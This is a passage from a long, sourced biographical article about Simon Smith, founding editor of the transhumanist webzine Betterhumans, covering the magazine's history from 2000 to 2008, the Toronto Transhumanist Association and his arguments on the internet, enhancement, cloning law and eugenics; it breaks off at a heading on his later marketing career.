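# Simon Smith, Founding Editor of Betterhumans

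## Smith's training and the movement he joined

Simon Smith is a Toronto journalist and digital strategist who founded Betterhumans, an online magazine of the early 2000s about transhumanism. Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Smith later went into health marketing, and since January 2024 he has been executive vice-president for generative AI at the agency Klick Health.

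Smith appears in the public record mainly because of the magazine Betterhumans. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, credited it with "a key role" in shaping the outlook the institute calls technoprogressive, which supports human enhancement together with public regulation and fair access (IEET, 2007). The institute is not a neutral source, since several of its members wrote for the magazine.

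### The movement around 2000

Transhumanists agreed more on their aim than on how to achieve it. Stephen Humphrey, who covered one of their conferences for the weekly NOW Toronto in 2004, met people who would call pacemakers, the internet and even the Atkins diet transhuman technologies, along with nanotechnology, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and the copying of minds into computers. In his report, *No death, please, I’m bionic*, he admitted that he had trouble finding a precise definition. He also credited the futurist FM-2030 with coining the word "transhumanism", though the biologist Julian Huxley had used it by 1957.

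Transhumanists use "posthuman" to mean a possible future being whose capacities far exceed those of present humans. Many regarded people alive today as a stage on the way there, hence "trans". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to predict. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a cleverer successor, which could then do the same. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. Some transhumanists thought a singularity likely, while others expected no such abrupt break.

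Two organisations mattered to a newcomer, and the Extropians were the older. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the group, and its email list was very busy. The Extropians' politics were at first plainly libertarian. They spoke of "spontaneous order", the idea that good arrangements emerge from free choices without a central planner, though More later replaced the phrase with "open society".

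The other was the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), an international membership body founded in 1998 by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce and now called Humanity+. Bostrom told NOW Toronto that its purpose was to give transhumanism a platform and help it become a more serious, academically respectable inquiry. Its members came from across the political spectrum and included social democrats who wanted governments to regulate the new technologies. The association also explained the movement's vocabulary. Bostrom (2003) opened its list of frequently asked questions with entries on transhumanism, the posthuman and the transhuman.

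The WTA was loosely organized for its first few years. That changed after 2001, when the sociologist James Hughes became its secretary. The association adopted a constitution, incorporated as a non-profit and began building up local chapters. It was not a rival to the Extropians, and in September 2002 its members voted to make More an honorary vice chair (Hughes 2002, *WTA NEWS September 22, 2002*). The same newsletter lists chapters or affiliates in Toronto, London, Chicago, Atlanta and a few other places, which often met over a meal. It also carries a series of appeals from individual enthusiasts who hoped to start a chapter.

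### Journalism, CareClinix and a return to university

Smith studied journalism at Ryerson University in Toronto (now Toronto Metropolitan University) from 1996 to 2000 and earned an honours bachelor's degree. The dates come from a surviving copy of his career profile on Stackforce, a talent-search site (*Simon Smith*). In August 2002, when members of the Extropians' email list were discussing whether they would buy a printed transhumanist magazine, Smith (2002) wrote that he had graduated from a journalism programme in Toronto and had spent the last two years of the degree on magazine journalism.

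That training had left him with a low opinion of print. He had been through the production of a printed magazine and called the process "completely nuts". An article could take months to get from commission to publication, while online he could publish at once. Postage might cost a magazine with 100 subscribers as much as the printing, and this readership was scattered across the world. For about $40 a month, he could keep ten gigabytes of material on a very good server and reach anyone. He also thought print excluded readers, because a small group of editors had to decide what was worth printing, whereas a website could publish mostly what its community wrote. He granted that print has many advantages, and repeated Isaac Asimov's example that a book still works after someone drops it in the water, but he expected electronic paper and tablet computers to catch up.

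Smith took his first editing job in December 1999, before he finished his degree. He joined CareClinix, a Toronto company whose platform connected patients with providers of alternative health care. Brightspark had incubated the company, and the supplement manufacturer Metagenics later bought it. As content editor, Smith wrote and edited health news, features and reference articles, and drew up the site's style guides, policies and procedures. After a year he became news and features editor, planning the daily news, longer articles and a multimedia health reference. He also oversaw the teams of researchers and writers and helped develop the company's own content management system, the software that stores and publishes a site's articles. He left in November 2001.

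This account of CareClinix comes only from Smith's own description of his work, in a profile that Stackforce reproduces. It is plausible enough, since by his own dating he started Betterhumans while still at CareClinix, and Betterhumans became a daily news site with home-built publishing software.

Smith took his second degree, a master's at the University of Toronto's Institute for the History and Philosophy of Science and Technology, between 2005 and 2007, when the magazine was already running. IEET reported in April 2007 that Betterhumans had turned into something closer to a community blog when its founder went back to school in that field. When George Dvorsky, his colleague at the magazine, recorded an interview with him in April 2006, he still introduced Smith as editor-in-chief. The announcement, *New audiocast* (2006), lists topics ranging from cryonics and life extension to systems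 theory and emergence, the study of how complex wholes come to have properties that their parts lack. The last two may owe something to the degree, though the announcement doesn't confirm it.

### How he came to transhumanism

Smith and Dvorsky both told NOW Toronto that they had come to transhumanism after intellectually restless periods. Between them, they had tried futurism, Eastern philosophies, left-leaning politics and mainstream secular humanism, among other things. Humphrey combined their accounts, so it is unclear which man had tried what.

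In September 2002, Smith was defending an article in which he had argued that the movement owed its spread to the internet. More and others felt he had slighted its earlier history. Smith (2002) answered that he knew about the Extropy Institute's beginnings. He wrote that every transhumanist he had met had either found the movement online, learned about it there or used the internet to promote it. He added that he had met many transhumanists over the previous year, and that his recent association with Mark Walker, a philosopher at the University of Toronto and a member of the WTA's board, had led him to the philosophical roots. So Smith already had a transhumanist website when he was still getting to know the people and reading the philosophy.

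### The Toronto Transhumanist Association

In the summer of 2002 Smith and Dvorsky started a Toronto chapter of the WTA. The Toronto Transhumanist Association (TTA) first met on 21 August, at a web development firm on King Street East. Seven people, including Smith and Dvorsky, talked for four hours. Dvorsky (2002) listed Smith as president and himself as vice-president in *Toronto Transhumanist Association*. Hughes later told WTA members that the two had been elected at that meeting. But Dvorsky's summary records no vote, and it describes the two officers opening the meeting with the organisation's history, so they had probably settled the titles beforehand.

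That evening, the members approved all but two items on a draft list of aims. They found helping people in the Toronto area to adapt to advanced technologies too broad an aim, and putting WTA principles into practice seemed redundant for a WTA chapter. They put off charging fees until there was more to offer, and somebody proposed a bake sale.

Smith's particular contribution to the group was his professional skill. The group wanted to become the place reporters called about such subjects, in a city with three major newspapers and the headquarters of the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation. He offered to help, and the members planned an information package for technology journalists.

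A press release followed within two weeks, and Dvorsky (2002) forwarded it to the email list in *TTA Press Release*. In it, the association presented transhumanism as a relative of humanism. Both favour rational ways of improving human life, but transhumanists would also use technology to change the human species directly. Walker, more boldly, spoke of "attempting to perfect ourselves". Smith warned that "as we develop increasingly powerful technology, ignorance and inaction become increasingly dangerous." He added that the potential was tremendous if people were informed and active, and he thought they were now starting to act on what they had read.

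The chapter was fairly active for its size. It met on 2 September to discuss the singularity over Indian food. On 26 September twelve people heard Walker speak on "Transhumanism as Platonism" in a vegetarian restaurant. *TTA Sep. 26 Meeting Review* (Dvorsky, 2002) reports that they stopped only when the staff turned them out at closing time. By then Hughes was calling Toronto one of the WTA's most active and organised chapters. Although he had good reason to encourage his volunteers, few of the other groups in his newsletter reported anything comparable.

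By December Smith and Mike LaTorra, who had organised a chapter in the American Southwest, had set up an online group where chapter officers could compare notes on what worked. Leon Kass, the chairman of the US President's Council on Bioethics, was a critic of efforts to extend human life. When he came to the University of Toronto on 2 December to give a talk called "Why Not Immortality?", the TTA put out a release headlined "Bush Bioethicist Thinks Canadians Should Die". Hughes (2002), in *WTA News December 16, 2002*, hoped other chapters would copy the method.

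In 2004 Dvorsky organised the WTA's annual conference, TransVision, in Toronto, where about 100 people filled a university lecture theatre. Humphrey interviewed Smith there and described him as the TTA's founder. Dvorsky later called both the TTA and Betterhumans defunct in a piece for Gizmodo Australia.

### Whether the records concern one man

Simon Smith is a common name, so the transhumanist editor and the marketing executive could in principle be two people. The Stackforce profile lists Betterhumans, the marketing agency Commune Media and Klick in a single career, but it copies what Smith wrote about himself, so it needs support from people who did not rely on his account.

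His education is the best evidence that the founder of Betterhumans and the Klick executive are the same person. The founder told the Extropians' list in 2002 that he had a journalism degree from a Toronto programme, and IEET reported in 2007 that he had gone back to study the history and philosophy of science. The executive has a journalism degree from Ryerson and a master's from the University of Toronto, according to The Org's *Simon Smith*, an entry in a directory of company staff, and his profile places the master's at the institute for the history and philosophy of science. The Org may well have drawn on the same profile, so its entry adds little. The 2002 messages and the IEET post are stronger evidence because they date from years before Smith first worked at Klick in 2012. It is hard to believe that a namesake in the same city took the same two degrees in the same order.

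A second link is Commune Media, the marketing agency Smith founded. *George Dvorsky*, a Fandom wiki entry, calls Betterhumans a wholly owned publication of that agency and names its founder as "media strategist Simon Smith". By the profile's dates, this could have been true only for about nine months, between July 2007, when Smith founded the agency, and April 2008, when he gave up the magazine. Dvorsky, his closest collaborator from the transhumanist years, also worked at the agency. The biography attached to IEET's *Journalism, Human Enhancement & The Singularity* (2013) lists Dvorsky as its director of operations, though this may have been out of date by then, since Smith dates the agency's sale to January 2011.

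The PharmaBrands Podcast's *Simon Smith, EVP Generative AI, Klick Health* credits Smith with almost 20 years in technology and healthcare communications, while he claims more than 25 in life sciences and technology. The two figures probably have different starting points. The shorter one fits a count from August 2005, when he took his first job at a healthcare marketing agency, and the longer one works only if it includes CareClinix and the early years of Betterhumans.

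## Founding and running Betterhumans, 2000 to 2008

### When it began and who founded it

Accounts of when Betterhumans began differ by more than a year. The career profile that Stackforce reproduces lists Smith as founder and editor-in-chief of Betterhumans from November 2000, when he was still content editor at CareClinix. Dvorsky has dated its start to 2001. Betterhumans Inc., the non-profit that now uses the name, says the website started in mid-2001, while IEET and NOW Toronto both give 2002.

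A company press release dated 28 April 2003 settles most of this. In it, Betterhumans (2003) gave March 2001 as the month its site went online. The release survives on a programming blog, where somebody reposted it in October 2013 with other releases that mention JavaScript. Its 2003 date is believable because the company also used it to invite readers to a Toronto party called "Betterhumans: Reloaded" on 15 May 2003, the day *The Matrix Reloaded* opened in North American cinemas. The company was writing two years after the site's launch, sooner than either NOW Toronto or IEET, and had no obvious reason to get the month wrong.

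So Smith most likely started work in November 2000 and opened the site in March 2001. Four months is a reasonable time for someone who had a full-time job and was also writing the publishing software. Dvorsky's year agrees with this. The mid-2001 date, which comes from an organisation whose leaders acquired the site in 2008, is only a little late. The 2002 date in Hughes's IEET post is too late for the launch, but he may not have meant it as a launch date. He wrote that the magazine had played its part in technoprogressive thinking "since 2002", the year Smith and Dvorsky started the Toronto chapter and became known to the wider movement.

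NOW Toronto also called Dvorsky a co-founder. Hughes, who knew both men, named Smith alone as founder and Dvorsky as assistant editor since the launch. The 2003 release lists Smith as editor-in-chief and Dvorsky as his deputy. When the two sold the magazine, Dvorsky himself said he had been there from the very beginning and had seen it through all its phases. So Smith was probably the sole founder, with Dvorsky as his closest colleague from early on.

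### What the site published

Volunteers ran Betterhumans, but it presented itself as a business in a 2003 release. It claimed to be "the premier provider" of information, analysis and opinion on the effects of new science and technology, and had put a trademark sign on its slogan, "Create the Future". The release described the site as a portal for "forward-thinking people" and did not use the word "transhumanism". Smith's career profile also omits the word and describes the magazine as a digital publication about emerging science, technology and health.

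Betterhumans published daily news, longer reports, opinion columns, interviews, book reviews, reference pages and event listings. Smith built the content management system himself. Such systems can publish stories on a site and also send them elsewhere in another format.

That second use mattered in 2003 because the company launched two syndication services along with its redesigned site. The free service let other websites show the latest Betterhumans headlines, each linked to the full article, by adding a short piece of JavaScript or subscribing to an RSS feed (a file that a site updates whenever it publishes). Organisations could license whole articles through the other service. The free service could bring readers to the site, and any licences sold would bring in revenue. Smith's profile credits him with the magazine's editorial, technical and revenue plans, but no figures for its income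 are public.

In the release, Smith said that people without the right resources were bound to be confused and frightened by advances such as cloning and genetic engineering, and he hoped the site and its syndication would help. Dvorsky had noticed in the magazine's recent growth that readers wanted to keep up with the news, but also to know how the advances would affect their own lives and how they could take part. The columns suited that second demand better than the news did.

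Hughes wrote a column every two weeks from 2003 to 2005 and used material from it in his book *Citizen Cyborg*. The other main columnists were Dale Carrico, an American rhetorician, and Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher and critic. All three were also connected with IEET, which makes the magazine look rather like the institute's house paper. The magazine also brought the institute at least one contributor, Anne Corwin, who discovered IEET through Betterhumans and later became a writer and intern there.

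Not all the columnists wrote as boosters. Hughes's "Monsters in the Media" examined, as its title indicates, how the media portrayed monsters. Carrico (2004) criticised his own side in *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"*, objecting to the use of "luddites" for opponents. He thought it disrespectful to the historical Luddites, who faced ruin whatever good the new machines might do later. The label was also usually false, since many people who opposed a technology that Carrico supported were in favour of others, and almost all of them relied on modern medicine and were grateful for it. The word was a common insult among transhumanists, so he was criticising some of his most likely readers.

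The interviews also covered topics other than human enhancement. Deputy editor Parish Mozdzierz interviewed Philippe Van Nedervelde, the international spokesman of the Lifeboat Foundation, which is concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Van Nedervelde said that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had alarmed the foundation's creator, Eric Klien, because technology was letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. The interview is undated, but it probably comes from the site's later years, because Mozdzierz held the title that Dvorsky had held in 2003.

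According to Smith's profile, Biomat.net, a network for biomaterials researchers, gave Betterhumans an award in 2004 as the top biotechnology website. If so, the magazine had some standing outside the movement, at least for its news.

### How many people read it

Nobody published audited traffic figures. The most specific number comes from Dvorsky, who reported that a column by Hughes had drawn 5,000 hits in just over a week. Strictly, a hit is any request to a server, so one page with several pictures produces several hits. But people also used the word for page views, which is the more likely meaning for a single article. Even then, the 5,000 views might have come from fewer than 5,000 people.

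The blog Fight Aging!, which covers research into longer healthy lives, gave a larger but vaguer estimate. In *Keeping Up With the Times* (2005), the blog's writer, who signs himself Reason, mentioned "tens of thousands of page views" and ten thousand people who might read a contributor's opinion. He was encouraging his readers to write for Betterhumans, not reporting a measurement. The two estimates are compatible, because an article that got 5,000 views in its first week could get several times that many over a year or two.

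These numbers are small for a news site but large for this movement. The Extropians' printed magazine had reached several thousand subscribers, and one column on Betterhumans could apparently get as many views in about a week, with no postage to pay. Smith's 2002 argument for publishing online looks sound on that evidence, at least for reaching readers, if not for making money.

### Handing the pages to the readers

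In June 2005 Smith opened the news section to contributions, letting users submit stories directly for an editor to approve or reject. He wrote that it had not been an easy decision and that it reflected "a significant change in my thinking about the site". He had already told the Extropians' list in 2002 that publishing what a community writes was one of the web's main advantages over print, but in the meantime he had been running something closer to a conventional newsroom, with editors choosing and writing the news.

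Reason reported one of Smith's motives, that online publishing suits people who love doing it, not those who want to make money. The company had been offering licences for its articles two years earlier, so the business had presumably disappointed. Smith also had less time, as he started a marketing job and his master's degree that year. Stories from volunteers cost nothing, although someone still has to read them. Smith commented under the post that contributions as good as Reason's would take the site in the right direction.

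In February 2006, the staff announced another redesign, which they called an "even more community-driven portal". In Fight Aging!'s *The New New Betterhumans* (2006), Reason admitted that he had been mildly sceptical of the change at first. He wrote that anyone who had managed an online community would laugh hollowly at the idea that it was easier than publishing news. But he was pleased with the result, and argued that a thriving community would do more to enlarge the movement than a traditional magazine could.

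His approval carries somewhat less weight because he was a friend of the site and, in the same post, thanked it for its early support of the Methuselah Foundation and its prize for anti-ageing research. He also gave no figures for visitors or contributions. His doubts are hard to find in what he wrote in 2005, when he wished everyone involved more power.

A commenter on the post, who described himself as a scientist working on ageing, disliked the magazine's name because, he said, the people behind it were no better than anyone else. He thought ordinary people would find it hard to identify with their goal and would take "transhumanist" to mean something like "delusional". He wanted to stop ageing without joining anything, and had turned down invitations to transhumanist meetings for that reason. Reason replied that supporters of longer life should be grateful to the transhumanists for some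 twenty years of promotion, and that anyone who disliked the labels was free to build a better movement. One comment proves little about the public, but Smith had set out to reassure people who were frightened by new technology, and the name alone had put off a sympathetic specialist.

By April 2007 Betterhumans was changing course again. Hughes announced on the institute's site that it was relaunching with regular columns by Corwin, Dvorsky, Blackford, himself and Michael Anissimov, who also contributed to IEET. Hughes planned to write about two of the institute's projects, Cyborg Life and Cyborg Buddha. The relaunch brought back regular columns by named writers, which had distinguished the magazine between 2003 and 2005. This suggests that readers' contributions had not been enough to sustain the site as a community blog, though Hughes didn't call those years a failure. He also had his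 own interest in the relaunch, because it gave his institute's writers an outlet.

Smith was editor-in-chief of the relaunched magazine only briefly. Dvorsky took over that role in November 2007, four months after Smith founded Commune Media, and Smith became publisher. Smith's profile lists him as editor-in-chief until April 2008, perhaps to simplify a few months' difference in title.

### The sale and h+ Magazine

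On 24 April 2008, Dvorsky announced on his blog Sentient Developments (2008) that he and Smith had sold Betterhumans to James Clement. He attributed the sale to "a change in our interests and business focus" and said he wanted to give someone else the chance to manage and reinvigorate the site. The business he meant was probably Commune Media, the magazine's reported owner. He wrote that he was somewhat sad to let the site go but thought Clement was the perfect person for the job. He did not give the price. Smith published his own notice, titled "Passing the Baton".

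Clement was an obvious buyer. He was a lawyer who had started several businesses and had been chief operating officer of the Maximum Life Foundation, a non-profit that promotes anti-ageing research. The WTA appointed him executive director from 1 September 2007 (*James Clement Appointed Executive Director for the World Transhumanist Association*, 2007, a press release carried by the Mormon Transhumanist Association). According to Smith's profile, the buyer was a company, Betterhumans LLC. Both accounts could be true if Clement made the purchase through that company. The later history from Betterhumans Inc. supports this, as it names Clement and Dan Stoicescu as the people then involved.

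The website was not reinvigorated as Dvorsky had hoped. According to Betterhumans Inc., it closed around late 2008, and h+ Magazine took over its functions. Smith and Dvorsky's magazine had lasted about seven and a half years online, including about half a year under its new owner.

The first issue of *h+* came out as a PDF in October 2008, edited by R. U. Sirius, who had co-founded the technology magazine *Mondo 2000*. Clement told KurzweilAI in *h+ transhumanist magazine launched* (2008) that he hoped to be printing the magazine by the second or third issue and was aiming at students and young professionals. Sirius described *h+* as a digital magazine in the traditional format, which he had chosen deliberately. Smith had done nearly the reverse, spending his last years as editor turning a magazine into a community.

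Sirius opened the issue by describing how he had been telling strangers that he worked on a transhumanist webzine to see whether they understood. None had the slightest idea what he meant, including people who worked at Google and Microsoft, though mentioning the singularity occasionally brought some recognition (H+ Magazine, 2008). His sample was whoever he happened to meet, but the test bears on Betterhumans' reach because those people often worked in technology, where such a site should have been best known.

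The publisher of h+ is less clear. Betterhumans Inc. claims to have published all five original issues, but the first issue's masthead lists Humanity+, the WTA's new name, as publisher and Clement only in the acknowledgments. KurzweilAI also called the magazine a Humanity+ launch, but described Clement as the publisher. He was running the association at the time of the sale, so people could easily have treated it and the company as one. Betterhumans LLC took over with the second issue, according to *H+ (Magazine)*, an entry in the online archive Anarchivism. Clement was therefore involved in all five issues, but the company published only the last four.

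The company announced that second issue in March 2009, in a release that Nanowerk published as *h+ explores the area where our daily lives and science fiction are merging* (2009). It reported more than 400,000 downloads of the first issue. This is the publisher's own count, and it measures downloads rather than readers, but it is far above any figure on record for the old website. Some of the older magazine's purpose survived in the company's stated aim of getting people to take an active part in "positive human change", which was similar to Smith's slogan.

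Betterhumans LLC gave up h+ after the fifth issue. The magazine stopped on 1 June 2010 and restarted on 20 July with Humanity+ as publisher and Sirius still as editor, as KurzweilAI reported in *H+ Magazine relaunches, published by Humanity+* (2010). From then on it was a website without separate issues. Clement kept the older name for Betterhumans Inc., a Florida non-profit that does biomedical research. In 2015 the Methuselah Foundation gave the non-profit money for stem-cell and gene-editing experiments. The short history on its website traces the organisation to the 2001 site but does not mention Smith or Dvorsky.

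## What Smith argued about transhumanism

Smith's opinions from these years survive mostly in emails, press releases and a few remarks to a reporter. The longest exchange is about an article he published on Betterhumans in September 2002.

### "No Internet, No Transhumanism"

Smith announced the article to the Extropians' email list on 7 September. He had planned to write about how transhumanists discovered the movement, and after contacting several of them he concluded that "without the Internet there would be no Transhumanism". He granted that this might be obvious to people already involved, but hoped that future historians would find it useful. According to a summary in the newsletter that Hughes edited, Smith reasoned that almost all earlier social movements had spread through channels other than the mass media, and that by 2002 the internet filled that role.

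Max More answered the same evening. He hadn't read the article, but he thought it would be "seriously misleading" if it matched Smith's announcement. He wrote that hardly anyone except a few IT specialists had used the internet before about 1991 to 1993, and that *Extropy* had already grown substantially before any reader found it by email. Before the web existed, FM-2030 was holding regular gatherings of transhumanists and the artist Natasha Vita-More had begun her transhumanist work. More agreed that the internet had been a tremendous boon and objected only to the idea that transhumanism could not have existed without it.

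More was right about that. Within two days, Smith admitted that his title was "a bit strong, even sensational" and said he was sure there would be transhumanism without the internet. But he still believed that it would never have spread as it had or affected as many people, and would probably have grown too slowly to have any impact. He joked that "No Internet, No Widespread, Global, Fast-growing Transhumanist Movement" would have been a lame title.

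Vita-More replied to Smith that afternoon. She argued that people in every era spread ideas by whatever means they have, from smoke signals to television, and that she could accept the title if it meant only that the internet was the medium of the day. Transhumanists had earlier used video, television, the telephone and print, and she imagined someone in orbit one day claiming that the movement began with an off-planet successor to the internet. She conceded that things might have looked different to people outside Los Angeles in the early years. That concession helps Smith more than her, because a movement that was hard to notice outside one city is roughly what one would expect if his narrower claim were right.

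Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who had helped Smith with the article, took a position between the two sides. He thought the net might not have caused transhumanism but had been crucial in forming it, and that without it the movement's ideas would likely have been very different. Olga Bourlin, another member of the list, agreed and compared the internet's effect to that of television on the American civil rights era. Her comparison also counts against Smith's starting point, since television is a mass medium.

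Smith's evidence for the claim about growth was weaker than he thought. It came from the transhumanists he had met, and because he ran a website and wrote to email lists, he would mostly have met people who used them. He also counted anyone who promoted the movement online, which includes More and Vita-More, though both were transhumanists before the web. His argument from cost is better. He doubted that Sandberg could have published his large online collection of transhumanist material as a book, and he knew he could not have created a magazine like his own in print.

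Other sources also support Smith on growth. Six months before the article, Hughes (2002) wrote in *The Politics of Transhumanism* that the contemporary movement had grown out of "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture". Bendle (2002), a scholarly article, noted the movement's major internet presence. The September newsletter is stronger evidence because nobody wrote it to prove the point. Groups in Chicago, London and San Francisco kept in touch through email lists, and people hoping to start chapters in Hungary, Ukraine and Venezuela gave only an email address as a contact. The new Immortality Institute had begun as a personal website with more than 450 members.

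In the same newsletter, Danila Medvedev, who had translated the transhumanists' FAQ into Russian, reported from Russia that interest in cryonics and nanotechnology was growing there. Yet most of the people interested had never heard of transhumanism, because there was nothing about it in the press or on the Russian internet. So people could take up the separate ideas without joining a movement. This is close to a natural experiment, but it can't show that a movement was missing because the internet lacked material on transhumanism, since the press lacked it too.

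The movement's in-person gatherings stayed small. Bailey (2004), in *The Transhumans Are Coming!*, estimated that about 125 people attended that year's Toronto conference, far fewer than a popular Betterhumans column seems to have reached. So Smith was probably right that the internet explains how widely transhumanism had spread by 2002. His guess that transhumanism would have had no impact without the internet is much harder to defend. *Extropy* at first found readers without it, and plenty of movements have become important through print and meetings alone.

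### Therapy, enhancement and longer life

Two years later Smith told NOW Toronto about the "big debate" over therapy and enhancement. "Transhumanists and a lot of bioethicists say it's arbitrary," he said, adding that it just depended on where you drew the line. He was reporting a view, but as a leading local transhumanist he presumably shared it.

Therapy restores normal function, and enhancement improves on it. Many people use the distinction to decide what doctors should do and what insurers or governments should pay for. Humphrey, the paper's reporter, gave the example of a bionic arm. Few people object when a man who is missing an arm gets one, but what if someone wants to replace a healthy arm with a mechanical one he likes better?

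Other cases are harder to classify as therapy or enhancement. A vaccine gives a healthy person resistance he would not otherwise have, yet doctors regard it as ordinary medicine. Or suppose two boys are equally short, one because his body makes too little growth hormone and the other because his parents are short. Growth hormone injections would be therapy for the first and enhancement for the second, although being short may be just as hard on both.

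Such cases show that the line between therapy and enhancement is hard to place and sometimes separates people whose needs look alike, but they don't show that the two are the same. Margaret Somerville, a bioethicist at McGill University, accepted that the new medicine could do an enormous amount of good, and wrote that "the issue is where we draw the line" between its ethical and unethical uses. The libertarian magazine Reason quoted her to mock her in *Yet Another Set of Muddled Anti-Transhumanist Bioethics Musings*. Smith used almost the same phrase, but he doubted the line because people had to choose where to put it, whereas she considered that choice the main task. Her line need not fall between therapy and enhancement, so she could accept his point and still oppose much of what transhumanists wanted.

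The Globe and Mail ran a written debate between a medical ethicist and a transhumanist in August 2003. According to Techdirt's *To Be Or Not To Be Transhumanist* (2003), the ethicist feared that transhumanists would go too far and make people less human. The transhumanist replied with examples of earlier breakthroughs that had improved people's lives. That is a good answer to someone who distrusts new technology in general, but a poor one to someone who accepts those breakthroughs and objects to a much larger change.

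Life extension is an awkward case for the distinction because ageing is normal. A drug that slowed ageing would be an enhancement by the usual definition, even if it prevented diseases that doctors already treat. Smith argued about this in November 2002, when the TTA protested against Leon Kass's visit. The press release that Dvorsky circulated quotes an earlier lecture in which Kass said that coveting a longer life was a sign and a cause of our failure to open ourselves to procreation and "any higher purpose". The association replied that life extension was a personal choice and that religiously influenced policy should not hold back research.

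Smith conceded that longer lives would pose challenges, but he wanted people to meet them through "informed dialogue" and not "the imposition of a conservative agenda". He said Kass's opinion mattered because Kass influenced American policy on ageing research, and the United States influenced the world. This was a fair reason for reporters to pay attention to an official adviser, but it doesn't answer Kass's argument about what the wish for a longer life does to people. The rest of the release was cruder. It listed Kass's views on feminism, gay rights and premarital sex, which have little to do with ageing, and Dvorsky accused Kass of a "pro-death agenda".

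Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the TTA's audience a more direct answer the following year. The Varsity's *Have you ever wanted to be more than just human?* (2003) quotes him as saying that people develop rationalisations to suppress their fear of death, such as the idea that death gives life meaning. His explanation of why people might believe this doesn't show that they are wrong.

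### Bill C-13

Smith took his most specific political position on a Canadian bill on assisted reproduction. In April 2003 the TTA asked members of parliament to amend Bill C-13, which would ban payment for sperm, eggs and surrogacy, and ban all human cloning. The health minister, Anne McLellan, held that people should donate sperm or eggs, or act as surrogates, only out of altruism. Smith asked how many friends most people had who would go through two weeks of injections, nine months of pregnancy and childbirth "out of the goodness of their heart". He said couples without such friends would be "doomed to a childless future".

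That was an exaggeration. Dvorsky predicted in the same release that couples would go to the United States or use unmonitored underground services, so he did not expect them all to stay childless. Smith also called the bill a reactionary attempt to prevent the commodification of reproduction, but did not say why commodification would be harmless. People who oppose paid surrogacy usually worry that money will lead poorer women to take medical risks they would otherwise refuse. Smith's point about the shortage of volunteers does not address that worry, though it shows how the ban would harm infertile couples.

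Smith also objected to the ban on therapeutic cloning, in which scientists would create a cloned embryo to harvest stem cells that match a patient. He said these cells might treat Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and paralysis, and that a ban would only move the research to other countries. These arguments could not persuade the many opponents who believed that destroying an embryo was wrong whatever the benefit. Parliament passed the ban in March 2004, after the government reintroduced the bill as C-6. The ban probably harmed Canadian biotechnology less than Smith feared, because within a few years researchers learned to make matching stem cells from a patient's own adult cells, without an embryo.

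### The word "eugenics"

In his 2005 paper *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom wrote that most transhumanists wanted enhancements to be widely available, adults to have broad discretion over which to use, and parents to normally have the right to choose them for their future children. This last demand leads critics to talk of eugenics.

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 from the Greek for "well-born" (NOW Toronto says Latin). Governments later used eugenic ideas to justify sterilising people without their consent, and Alberta kept its sterilisation law until 1972. Smith told NOW Toronto that the term was "tainted". Humphrey found that most transhumanists avoided it, but some passionately defended it and wanted to reclaim it. One argument for reclaiming it is that the great wrong of the old programmes was coercion, and parents who choose freely coerce nobody.

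Smith's caution made practical sense. In 2002 a man calling himself Marcus Eugenicus posted links to racialist groups on the WTA's web ring, and the association formally dissociated itself from him. He later founded a group that aimed to breed a superior race for "intelligence and patriotism". After that, a transhumanist who called himself a eugenicist would have had to explain what kind he meant.

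But critics object to more than the word "eugenics". If most parents chose the same few traits, the result might look much like what the old eugenicists wanted, even without a government ordering it. Some disabled people add that selecting against a condition passes judgment on those who live with it. Smith's published remark doesn't address either objection. MercatorNet's essay *Transhumanism* accuses transhumanists of knowing that their ideas frighten people and trying to reduce that fear, and gives the WTA's 2008 name change as an example. A reader who shares that suspicion would probably see the avoidance of "eugenics" as another example.

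### Informed people and new technology

In Betterhumans' April 2003 press release, Smith hoped to do more than calm fears of new technology. He said that "if educated and empowered people act appropriately", advances could bring everyone better health, freedom and prosperity. The company urged people to help steer biotechnology, nanotechnology and other fields. Five months earlier, Smith had called for informed dialogue about ageing on the same basis.

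The word "appropriately" is the weak point, because Smith seems to have expected that people who understood the new technologies would mostly welcome them, yet Kass and Somerville understood them well and still objected. The opposition was also broader than the "conservative agenda" he complained of. Utne's *The Next Digital Divide* describes enemies among environmentalists and the anti-biotech left, some of whom allied with the right. Information can't settle whether an embryo has rights, even if it corrects mistakes about what cloning involves. Still, Smith's more modest claim, that people need information before they can influence a technology at all, is hard to dispute.

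In *A Brief Paean To Betterhumans*, published on Fight Aging!, the blogger Reason called the site the public face of transhumanism, at least by readership and online presence, and praised it for bringing the movement's ideals to the public. He thought large medical research programmes needed public support to win funding, and that outlets like Betterhumans helped build that support. He also liked the news coverage because the editors knew which goals mattered most, such as defeating age-related disease, so Smith's readers were getting information from people who had already decided which way technology should go.

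Smith also had a small part in the movement's reference text, the Transhumanist FAQ. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?* lists him among twenty people who contributed useful comments "of either substance or form" to version 2.0, along with Dvorsky, Hughes and Walker. He is not on a shorter list of people who had been especially helpful. The acknowledgments don't record which entries he commented on, so nobody can safely attribute any of the FAQ's answers to him, including the one under "Do transhumanists advocate eugenics?"

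No full article by Smith from Betterhumans appears to be available online today. A short passage survives because Vita-More liked it and copied it into her reply to Smith. It concerns a manifesto, signed by Vernor Vinge and others, that was launched aboard the Cassini-Huygens spacecraft in October 1997.

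## From digital marketing to generative AI

### Marketing work, 2005 to 2017

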